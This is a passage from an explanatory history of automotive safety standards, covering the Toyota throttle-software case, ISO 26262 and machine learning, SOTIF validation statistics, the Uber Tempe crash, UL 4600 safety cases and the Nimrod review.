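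Nobody showed that a specific software fault had occurred in Bookout's car. The system could not record what the software was doing before a crash, so a fault could have happened without leaving a trace. The plaintiffs only had to convince the jury that a defect more likely than not caused the crash, whereas NASA had looked for physical proof. On the public evidence, the plaintiffs made a good case that Toyota's design had dangerous weaknesses, but a less certain case that these weaknesses caused the crash.

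In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a separate US criminal investigation. The Justice Department said Toyota had misled consumers by concealing safety problems and making deceptive statements about them. The case concerned only floor mats and sticking pedals, so it is not evidence of whether software caused any crash, but it shows that a false safety claim can be costly even when no standard governs it. Prosecutors deferred the charges for three years while an independent reviewer was to examine Toyota's safety processes.

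### Voluntary guidelines as evidence in court

Toyota had no legal duty to follow the MISRA guidelines and did not claim to have done so, but Koopman used them to show what careful carmakers could have done. He thought the throttle probably needed MISRA level 3, and listed the practices this would have required. In testimony quoted in Mecrisp Stellaris Folkdoc's *Critical Systems*, Barr called the safety architecture "a house of cards".

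Much of the argument concerned MISRA C, MISRA's 1998 rules for using the programming language C safely. NASA checked 35 of the rules and found 7,134 violations. Barr's team, looking more widely, found about 80,000. Toyota explained that its own coding rules were older than MISRA C.

Koopman cited Toyota data showing about one major bug for every 30 violations of coding rules. At that rate, the violations Barr counted would mean more than 2,600 major bugs. But the data came from entertainment software, and most of the violations NASA counted were minor matters of style. A high count suggests carelessness but doesn't show that any violation was dangerous. NASA also noted that Toyota's private coding rules had prevented ordinary checking tools from working properly, so engineers had to build special tools and inspect some of the code by hand.

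Bookout's case was the only one about the throttle software to reach a verdict, and because it was settled, no higher court ruled on how much weight voluntary guidelines deserve. The case still shows that a company can face awkward questions about a standard it was free to ignore. MISRA's *Guidelines For The Use Of The C Language In Vehicle Based Software* (1998) also warned users that compliance with any standard "does not of itself confer immunity from legal obligations".

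German law is stricter about the defence that other manufacturers did the same. Helmig explains that in a case about airbags, the Federal Court of Justice required manufacturers to take every feasible and reasonable safety measure that matched the state of science and technology when they put the product on the market. The court did not limit this duty to what was customary in the industry, since custom may lag behind what is possible.

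For a carmaker, this makes ISO 26262 close to a minimum. Helmig says the standard is so widely used that companies have to comply with it in practice, but doubts that compliance would satisfy the court. The standard does not require companies to apply current research on accidents and driver behaviour, and it lets engineers rely on their own assumptions about drivers. A company that launched a car in 2017 could not safely assume that a standard from 2011 still reflected the latest science. Helmig adds that companies must also warn drivers about the remaining risks.

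The German test encourages companies to use draft standards, because a published draft can show what experts knew before the final version appeared. The lack of a standard is also a weak defence under this test if the relevant research already existed.

### The second edition and machine learning

The first edition of ISO 26262 was hard to apply to computer chips, which designers usually assemble partly from other companies' components. *History of ISO 26262* (McLellan, 2018) draws on an interview in which Kurt Shuler, a chip-industry executive on the revision committee, said that ambiguous wording had led companies to do too much work because they chose the most cautious interpretation. The second edition, published in 2018, added a part on semiconductors and extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles. The committee moved hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as bright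 sunlight overwhelming a camera, to a separate document on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

By then carmakers were using machine learning to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. The MISRA guidelines had listed neural networks as an emerging technology in 1994, in a passage of about a page. ISO 26262 still assumed that people would write software as instructions that other people could read.

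Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked how much of the standard's first edition would apply to a component trained on data. The part on software lists 75 techniques, of which 34 concern individual units of software. The researchers sorted these 34 by whether engineers could use them unchanged, could adapt them, or could not apply them, and about 40% fell into the last group.

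Testing a component at the limits of its input range works for any software, because the tester does not need to see inside it. Engineers can also inject faults into a neural network by changing its weights or breaking its connections. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs adapting because nobody can read a network the way they read code. A rule against using the same variable name twice is meaningless for a network.

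The count understates the loss at the higher integrity levels, where the danger was greatest, because many of the highly recommended techniques that did carry over belonged to the lower levels. It also includes losses that do no harm, such as a rule about variable names when a network has none to confuse. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite later work by Salay's group, which found that about 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques could apply directly or with changes. They note that this work did not measure how well the techniques catch failures specific to machine learning.

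A deeper difficulty is that, under ISO 26262, engineers should fully specify what each component does, then check the finished component against the specification. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can specify that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which helps reject some false detections, but they also have to rely on training examples. These cannot cover everything the car will encounter, and may contain few of the rare situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

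Engineers also expect a trained component to make mistakes, so they estimate its error rate and have to design the rest of the car to cope with it. In ordinary software, they can treat each error as a fault and try to remove it. Retraining a neural network on slightly different data can completely change its internal structure, so earlier safety work may no longer apply.

Salay and colleagues suggested using two pedestrian detectors with different models and training data, and treating any disagreement as a warning. But in the Knight and Leveson experiment, programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs. Two detectors could likewise both miss a pedestrian in unusual clothing, which would produce no warning. Another suggestion was to let the trained component choose only among actions that ordinary software had already determined to be safe.

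They said the standard should not encourage "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because such systems have no separate components for engineers to specify and test. In other cases, they wanted the standard to state the intent of each technique, so that developers could meet it by other means. For instance, a rule about variable names could become a requirement to use accepted methods of making software clear.

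*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examined the software requirements one by one and proposed changes, but only for machine learning in individual components. Radlak and colleagues found that neither the second edition of ISO 26262 nor the new SOTIF document explained how to assure a trained component, and that IEC 61508 explicitly recommended against using artificial intelligence. They proposed fitting the extra work on data and training into the documents that ISO 26262 already required, because a new standard would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict the existing ones.

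## Driver assistance and the standard for hazards without faults, 2016–2022

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is heading into a low sun. Glare obscures part of the camera's picture, the software fails to recognise a pedestrian, and the car does not brake. Nothing has broken, and the software is working as written. The maker can truthfully claim conformity with ISO 26262, but that standard covers malfunctions and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe, so the claim does not address this hazard. ISO acknowledged the assumption in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard it wrote to cover such hazards.

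In May 2016 a Tesla in Florida, with its Autopilot assistance system on, hit a lorry's trailer crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Neither the driver nor the car had braked. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It explained that automatic braking systems of the time were meant to prevent rear-end collisions and could not reliably deal with crossing traffic.

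Autopilot was a level 2 system on the 0-to-5 scale that engineers use for driving automation. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 it controls both, but the driver must watch the road. From level 3 upwards the system monitors the road itself, and at levels 4 and 5 it doesn't need a person to take over.

### Splitting the work from ISO 26262

ISO calls the missing subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, SOTIF was originally planned as Part 14 of ISO 26262, but its scope and complexity held up the revision. In *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019), Kurt Shuler, a chip-industry executive on the revision committee, said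 that the decision to write a separate standard was a "close vote" and that some people doubted the need for one. Shuler thought SOTIF was useful and necessary, but not sufficient.

Splitting the work let ISO publish the second edition of ISO 26262 in 2018 without waiting for agreement on a much less settled subject. But carmakers could go on citing ISO 26262 alone, and customers might not realise what the claim left out.

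ISO issued *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, ISO/PAS 21448. It covered emergency systems and automation at levels 1 and 2, with a warning that higher levels might need additional measures. Only its short lists of objectives are binding. All the methods and worked examples are advice, and a company can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has achieved them.

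This was a sensible way to write an interim document. Unlike Britain's Ministry of Defence, which had demanded proofs, ISO required no methods that it might later have to withdraw. But a company claiming to comply with ISO/PAS 21448 had chosen both its methods and the level of risk it would accept, so the claim meant little to anyone who had not read the company's argument.

### How the method works

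A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what a system can do or in what its designers specified. A camera that works poorly in glare has an insufficiency of performance. A car has an insufficiency of specification if nobody specified how it should respond to an unusual road sign. Either may do no harm for years, until the car encounters a triggering condition, such as low sun or the unusual sign.

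Engineers can therefore start from the camera's known weaknesses and look for situations that would expose them. They can also start from a list of weather conditions, roads and human behaviours and ask how the car would respond to each.

Human behaviour includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. A driver who uses a motorway system in town may trigger an error directly, because the system might not recognise a stop sign. A driver who falls asleep can't correct the system's errors, but doesn't cause them. In an example from ISO (2022), a level 2 car has a camera that monitors the driver, and an accident happens only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and the camera misses the inattention. The steering error and the camera's error can have separate triggering conditions.

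The method sorts driving scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for a low sun:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car detects the glare and relies more on its radar | Tests have shown that the car brakes for a certain kind of reflection |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the situation, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the car would do something dangerous |

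Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios. When they find one, they improve the system or restrict its use until the scenario is no longer hazardous, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In one of ISO's examples, a radar mistakes objects on the road for obstacles. The engineers fix every known case except a moving drinks can, which they accept because they assume a car will rarely encounter one.

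### From a low sun to a number of kilometres

The most detailed example in ISO/PAS 21448 is a car that brakes when it should not. A low sun can also cause this if the camera system misidentifies a reflection as a stationary car. The car with the camera then brakes hard, and the driver behind runs into it.

In ISO's model, the system brakes when it detects an object and predicts a collision, both with enough confidence, and little time remains. Engineers can prevent false stops by requiring more confidence, but the car will then miss more real pedestrians. If a driver-assistance system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver is about as safe as in a car without the system. A false stop, however, creates a new danger, which may be why ISO worked through that case.

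The analysis starts with the hazard, a rear-end collision after unneeded braking. Engineers consider its severity and whether the people involved could avoid it, much as under ISO 26262, but they do not assign an integrity level. They may limit how hard or how long the car can brake. In ISO's example, the system works only between 5 and 80 km/h, and the goal is to avoid any unneeded braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. This goal also defines the event that testers have to count.

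Next comes the acceptance criterion, which sets how much risk is tolerable. ISO's example takes it from accident statistics, on the principle that the system should not expose its owner to more risk of a rear-end collision than a car without it. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes a heavy reliance on such data across the industry. The calculation is:

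tolerable distance between false stops = P × C × (N × K / A)

N is the number of cars on the road, K the distance each travels in a year, and A the number of rear-end collisions a year. P is the share of false stops that end in a collision. Engineers estimate P by simulating many following distances and reaction times. C is a safety margin.

In an invented example, 10 million cars each drive 12,000 km a year and have 30,000 collisions in total, or one every 4 million km. If 5% of false stops end in a collision and C is 1, the car is allowed at most one false stop every 200,000 km.

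The validation target is the test result that would show the car meets the criterion. Driving 200,000 km without a false stop gives only 63% confidence that it does, by the zero-failure formula. For 95% confidence, the target would be about 600,000 km without a false stop.

With C set to 1, this criterion is generous because it allows false stops to cause as many rear-end collisions as already happen. The total would then rise unless the system prevented at least as many as it caused. Setting C to 10 would limit the added collisions to a tenth of the present number, but it would raise the target to 6 million km.

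Testers can drive much less if they know the triggering condition. If cars spend 2% of their distance facing a low sun, and make false stops only then, the tolerable rate in those conditions is one every 4,000 km. Testers could show this by driving 12,000 km into the sun, but they would have to think of testing that condition. ISO's sample plan for collecting data assigns 15% of the driving to dusk and has separate entries for fog and snow, but none for driving into the sun.

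A problem that is rare across the fleet can also be frequent and serious for a few people. A driver who commutes east every morning might meet the same reflection every sunny day. ISO therefore adds that a low probability across the fleet is not enough if a particular structure makes a car brake excessively every time.

### The 275 million miles

Deaths, unlike false stops, are too rare to test for. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars drove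 themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Even this assumes that nobody dies during the test. After a single death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. If the cars' death rate were the same as for human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

A company could feasibly drive enough miles to test for less serious outcomes. The formula gives about 4 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Passing those tests would not show that the company's cars would cause few deaths, since they might avoid minor bumps in town but occasionally fail to detect a stopped lorry on a motorway.

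The figure of 275 million miles applies to fully automated cars. A similar test of driver assistance would measure the car and the driver together, so the result would depend on how attentive the drivers were. Test drivers also step in to prevent accidents, so engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done alone.

### What simulation and scenario tests can replace

ISO/PAS 21448 lets developers replace some road testing with simulation and experience from similar systems. Developers can specify an acceptable split between real and simulated distance, but the document does not suggest one.

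Simulation is most useful for known conditions. Engineers can simulate a pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet road with the sun at every angle, while on a real road they would have to wait for those conditions. They can also run each new version of the software on recorded drives to check whether an earlier false stop has returned.

But if the simulator's model of glare leaves out dirt on the windscreen, simulating more sunsets will not reveal a failure that requires both glare and dirt. Longer lists of conditions help only to a limited extent. Radlak and colleagues cite work that identified 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision, which form more than a million pairs. For fully automated cars, the later standard implicitly requires generated scenarios that cover the real world, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

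Engineers can also get more information from each kilometre of driving by recording every time the car would have braked if its settings had been more sensitive. This turns up false detections far more often than actual false stops do. To work out the rate of false stops from these detections, engineers must assume that the two have a stable relationship.

Another option is to let the car brake only when two independent sensors agree, and to test each sensor separately against a much easier target. This works only if the sensors rarely fail together. A camera and a radar are a good pair because glare does not affect radar. However, ISO lists metal bridges as a cause of false braking by radar, so a metal bridge at sunset might cause errors in both.

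### From the interim specification to the full standard

Engineers soon applied ISO/PAS 21448 beyond levels 1 and 2. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a white paper by eleven companies, included steps for developing machine-learning components. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, covered ISO/PAS 21448 (ISO, 2020). Radlak and colleagues modelled their proposals for machine learning on ISO/PAS 21448.

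ISO put a draft of the full standard to a vote from January to April 2021. On the cover of the draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), ISO warned that the text could change and that nobody should yet refer to it as an International Standard. Chaussis (2021), a safety expert at Renault, nevertheless described the draft as ready for "operational applications". ISO published the full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022 and began withdrawing the interim specification the same month.

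| | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 54 pages | 181 pages |
| Automation levels | 1 and 2, higher with extra measures | 1 to 5 |
| What sets off the hazard | A triggering event | A triggering condition, which may build up gradually |
| Criterion and target | A validation target is one example of an acceptance criterion | Separate definitions |
| Methods for judging the remaining risk | 12 | 16 |
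| After release | No clause | A clause on monitoring cars in use |

ISO's list of the main changes does not give reasons, so it is hard to tell how much came from companies' experience with the interim text. The wider scope matches what companies were already trying to do. The 2021 draft also had about 19 pages on how to structure a safety argument and eight on how to reduce testing, which users of the interim text had largely had to work out for themselves.

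Practice before 2019 also contributed. The braking example came from an earlier presentation, probably a 2012 talk on unintended deceleration, given at a German industry conference and listed in the full standard's bibliography.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that ISO 21448 does not clearly define "hazardous event" or SOTIF itself. If one company counts any unneeded braking and another counts only unneeded braking that lasts more than 340 milliseconds, they can report the same rate for cars that behave quite differently. This would matter more if regulators relied on the standard. The British standards body BSI (2022) said that United Nations vehicle regulations might cite it, which would make it a means of compliance for vehicle approval. ISO has since approved work on a second edition.

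### Whether anyone can show that the unknown hazards are few

The main objection to the method is that it cannot cover scenarios nobody has thought of. If a developer reports finding no new hazards for a month, there may be few left, or the developer may be looking in the wrong places.

In ISO/PAS 21448, ISO describes the ultimate goal as an argument that the unknown hazardous area is "sufficiently small", but also tells developers to shrink it as much as they can "with an acceptable level of effort". A developer could make an acceptable effort and still leave too much risk.

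Statisticians can reply that nobody needs to list the unknown hazards to put an upper limit on their total rate. If a car drives 600,000 km without a false stop, in conditions that match those its owners will meet, the resulting limit covers even causes that nobody has imagined. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) interprets ISO 21448 as requiring this kind of testing for unknown scenarios. Such testing works for false stops, but for deaths it would again require 275 million miles of driving.

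Developers can also estimate how fast they are still finding new hazards. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, that puts this rate at roughly the number of hazards seen exactly once divided by the distance driven. Suppose 600,000 km of early testing reveals 20 different causes of false stops, six of which occurred only once. The car will then meet a new cause about every 100,000 km. That is twice the tolerable rate in the example above, even if the engineers fix all 20 causes and introduce no new ones. The rule can show that a developer should keep testing, but not how serious the next hazard will be.

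Another reply is that driver assistance does not have to be perfect, because an attentive driver can correct many of its mistakes. This is a good reason to have started with levels 1 and 2. The argument weakens if drivers come to trust the system and stop watching, and it fails at level 4, where the system can't count on anyone to take over. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that an automated car must also avoid leaving the conditions its makers designed it for, which is the driver's job with driver assistance.

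A third reply, found in the monitoring clause of ISO 21448, is to keep checking after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in under three months. But if those cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die over that distance. The maker would also have to collect the data, and could not simply add up miles driven with different versions of the software.

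The objection is therefore weak against a modest claim about driver assistance, such as a limit on false stops, but much stronger against a claim, made before release, that a fully automated car will kill fewer people than human drivers do. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, compares the problem with certifying airliners. Most large airliners have turned out to have low accident rates, but the FAA has to decide in advance whether a new type will be one of them or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

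## UL 4600, a standard for safety arguments, 2018–2023

When companies test driverless cars on public roads, an employee usually sits behind the wheel, ready to take over if the car makes a mistake. The claim that such a test is safe depends heavily on that person paying attention. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

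The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within the system's braking limits. Uber had designed the system to leave hard braking to the operator when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while it was driving the car. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per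 hour.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

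Uber already had evidence that this safeguard was weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators on in-car video breaking its ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. Managers rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the operator in the crash, who had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor.

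No rule required Uber to write down why it considered its tests safe. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them, and Arizona had no safety review for test programmes. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and that Arizona introduce a review.

### Two years from idea to standard

Five weeks after the crash, Mike Wagner gave a talk on driverless cars at an event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American non-profit that writes safety standards. Wagner ran Edge Case Research, a company that works on the safety of autonomous systems. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL's Deborah Prince then began discussing a possible standard with him. Philip Koopman, Edge Case's chief technology officer and one of the experts who had testified against Toyota, became the lead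 technical contributor.

Edge Case had a commercial interest in the result. In slides for a mine-safety partnership, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) of Edge Case wrote that developers needed products to collect the evidence for a safety case.

But the company did not control the vote. UL released a draft for review in October 2019, and a panel of 31 experts approved the standard after considering hundreds of comments. The panel's members came from organisations including Nissan, Intel, the driverless-car developers Aurora and Argo AI, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Uber also had a seat, and had published its own safety case framework in July 2019. Its new head of safety, Nat Beuse, had previously worked for NHTSA.

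UL published UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. It also let the public read the draft the panel had voted on, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), which is almost identical to the first edition.

The second edition followed in March 2022, with revised requirements for the safety case, hazard logs, sensors and object tracking. Another panel had meanwhile been working on a separate standard for driverless trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, the panel's members concluded that trucks did not differ enough from cars to need one, and UL merged the two panels. The third edition brought trucks into the main document in March 2023, mostly by adding examples, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains. This was easier because UL 4600 sets no stopping distances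 or failure rates that would have needed changing for heavier vehicles.

### What a developer has to do

Under UL 4600, a developer must write a safety case covering the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety. The scope statement in Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a few specific items, such as a hazard log, but allows any reasonable way of finding the hazards and prescribes no overall design process. Developers can use work done under ISO 26262 or the SOTIF specification as part of the case.

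Most of the first edition's 281 pages consist of prompts, reminders of topics the safety case may need to cover. One covers lightning striking a moving vehicle, and another covers black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac. The standard grades prompts from "recommended" to "mandatory" and labels some as pitfalls (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). A developer can skip topics that do not apply to its vehicle. The prompts give a new company the benefit of other people's experience, but they cannot alert it to a hazard that nobody on the panel had thought of.

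Unlike DO-178C, UL 4600 makes each developer write down the reasons behind its evidence, and it provides criteria for judging them.

Development team members with the right expertise then assess the technical substance of the case. An independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. The assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

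### A claim and the measurements that could refute it

The developer must also keep testing the safety case against experience, using safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post that credits Aaron Kane as co-author, defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. How smoothly a car takes corners is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

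An invented example, based on the situation in Tempe, might look like this:

| Part of the safety case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At night, on roads with a 45 mph limit, the car responds early enough to stop for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Argument | Two kinds of sensor can each detect the pedestrian, and the car slows for anything moving into its path, even if it cannot tell what the thing is |
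| Evidence | Track tests with moving dummies, some pushing bicycles; replays of recorded night drives; braking tests |
| Leading indicator | Late responses, at most 1 in 10,000 crossings |
| Lagging indicator | Collisions with pedestrians, at most 1 per 100 million km |

A leading indicator gives warning before anyone is hurt. Suppose the fleet records 50,000 crossings, so that the threshold allows five late responses. Seven would be weak evidence against the claim, since a fleet exactly at the threshold would have seven or more about a quarter of the time. The chance of its having 14 or more is below one in a thousand, so after 14 the developer should treat the claim as refuted. Ratiu and colleagues list actions the developer could then take, including lowering the cars' speed, keeping them out of certain areas, and grounding the whole fleet.

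A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened. A fleet exactly at the threshold has about a 10% chance of at least one collision in 10 million km, so a single collision is weak evidence against the claim. Two collisions would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of two or more is about 0.5%, but by then the cars would have hit two people. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone.

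Staying within the thresholds does not prove the claim. If the sensors miss a pedestrian completely, the car may not record a crossing, so the count of late responses stays low even though the claim is false. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, add that nobody can guarantee in advance that leading indicators will predict accidents, or will do so early enough for anyone to act. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by flagging any accident that no leading indicator predicted. This would reveal a gap in the indicators only after an accident.

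### "Isn't it too early for a standard?"

Koopman answers no to this question in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which he last updated in September 2021. His answer depends on several premises that can be checked separately.

He starts from the premise that UL 4600 is a way to judge whether a developer's explanation of safety is credible, and that it does not require any particular technology or design. The text supports him. A company can use any sensors and software, so the standard should not prevent the design of driverless cars from changing.

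He adds that developers can leave out topics that do not apply and add others that their vehicles need. UL added trucks easily, which is some evidence for this. But somebody has to judge whether a company was right to leave a topic out. FAA offices often disagreed about what was good enough under DO-178B, and UL 4600 lets a company give that decision to its own staff.

His last premise is that UL can revise the standard quickly. He expected an update every year or two, and the editions of 2020, 2022 and 2023 kept to that pace. But in June 2026, ANSI's web store still listed the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. The panel may have found little to change, though driverless cars developed a good deal in those three years.

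Together these premises make a good case that UL 4600 will not lock in outdated vehicles, but they don't address the risk that it codified its method of assurance too early. UL 4600 requires a safety case, and there is little evidence that safety cases make products safer. If requiring one was a mistake, it would do less harm than the Ministry of Defence's early demand for proofs, because UL 4600 is voluntary and a company can include proofs, tests or anything else useful in its case. Waiting also had drawbacks, since companies were already driving these cars on public roads and choosing their own safety criteria.

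UL 4600 would not have governed Uber's tests in Tempe, though, because it does not cover road tests of prototypes. A separate guideline, J3018 from the engineering society SAE International, covers the training and qualification of test drivers.

### No pass mark and no duty to publish

When Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced UL 4600, it said the standard set no pass-or-fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Beuse said Uber's main claim was that its vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Each company has to decide what "sufficiently" means, so two could both conform to UL 4600 even if one accepted twice as many deaths per mile as the other.

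The panel had good reason to leave out a threshold for deaths, since no company could feasibly drive enough miles before release to test it. As a result, a city official who learns that a company conforms to UL 4600 still doesn't know how many crashes to expect, and regulators who want a limit on risk have to set it themselves.

The official may not even learn that a company has conformed to the standard. Mobility Engineering reports that conforming earns no special certificate and that a company might not announce it. Koopman said of the assessor's approval that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessor's report describes how far the company has met the standard but does not reveal the safety case, which the company need not show to outsiders.

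Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish a full safety case, which could give away much of a design to competitors. But outsiders can't judge an argument they haven't read. A company could publish its indicators, thresholds and results while keeping the design secret. Ratiu and colleagues mention earning public trust this way as one use for indicators.

### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006 had already shown the danger of weak arguments in impressive documents. Fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board.

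According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, later described the safety case's faults to nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He said that it took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, yet left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The crews and engineers who operated the Nimrods had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

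The Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because most of it came from easier conditions, when the aircraft were newer and the air force used them less intensively than it did from the late 1990s. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

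UL 4600 has provisions that address several of the failings Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases, but none of them is a complete remedy:

| Failing | Relevant provision in UL 4600 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writers missed an obvious hazard | Prompts list hazards to consider | The developer answers a prompt badly |
| Writers set out to show that the aircraft was safe | Indicators can refute claims | The developer chooses weak indicators or lenient thresholds |
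| Nobody used the document after its approval | Developers must respond to indicator results | The response comes too late |
| Auditors checked the process and not the substance | The developer's experts assess the substance | They may be reluctant to find fault with their own team's work |

An audit for completeness would probably have noticed that 40% of the Nimrod's risks were still open. It would be less likely to catch a neat, fully referenced argument that was wrong. Using an outside firm doesn't guarantee that such errors are caught either, since the Nimrod project had an independent adviser. A developer working through 281 pages of requirements and prompts may also struggle to follow Haddon-Cave's advice that safety cases should be succinct and "document-lite".

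Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them, rename them "risk cases", and write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In his view, the Nimrod shows how badly people can carry out the method, and that a bad safety case can be worse than none because it gives false reassurance.

### Bias, cost and the missing evidence

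Nancy Leveson of MIT thinks confirmation bias is a deeper problem. As *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her concern, engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Indicators help with this because engineers have to say in advance what would prove them wrong.

Leveson also wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries using safety cases and goal-based approaches, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson notes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this statement attracted particular attention in the American debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The higher accident rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation. A fairer test would compare similar oil platforms with and without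 safety cases.

Researchers who favour safety cases admit that they too lack good evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very little systematic research on whether the work improves safety enough to justify its substantial cost. The existing evidence is mostly interviews and accounts of successful projects. They point out that a safety case that achieves nothing still does harm, because it probably takes money from other safety work.

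They reply that the same is true of most safety activities, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. The main alternative they mention is a detailed prescriptive standard for each industry. Such a standard was hardly available for driverless cars in 2020, because the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it.

Habli and his colleagues want researchers to observe how engineers write and use safety cases, since no company is likely to pay to develop the same product twice as an experiment. The obstacles they list include a shortage of public examples and companies' inability to share data. UL 4600 does little to remove either obstacle, because it lets developers keep their safety cases private.

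## Driverless cars in service while rules were being written, 2020–2026

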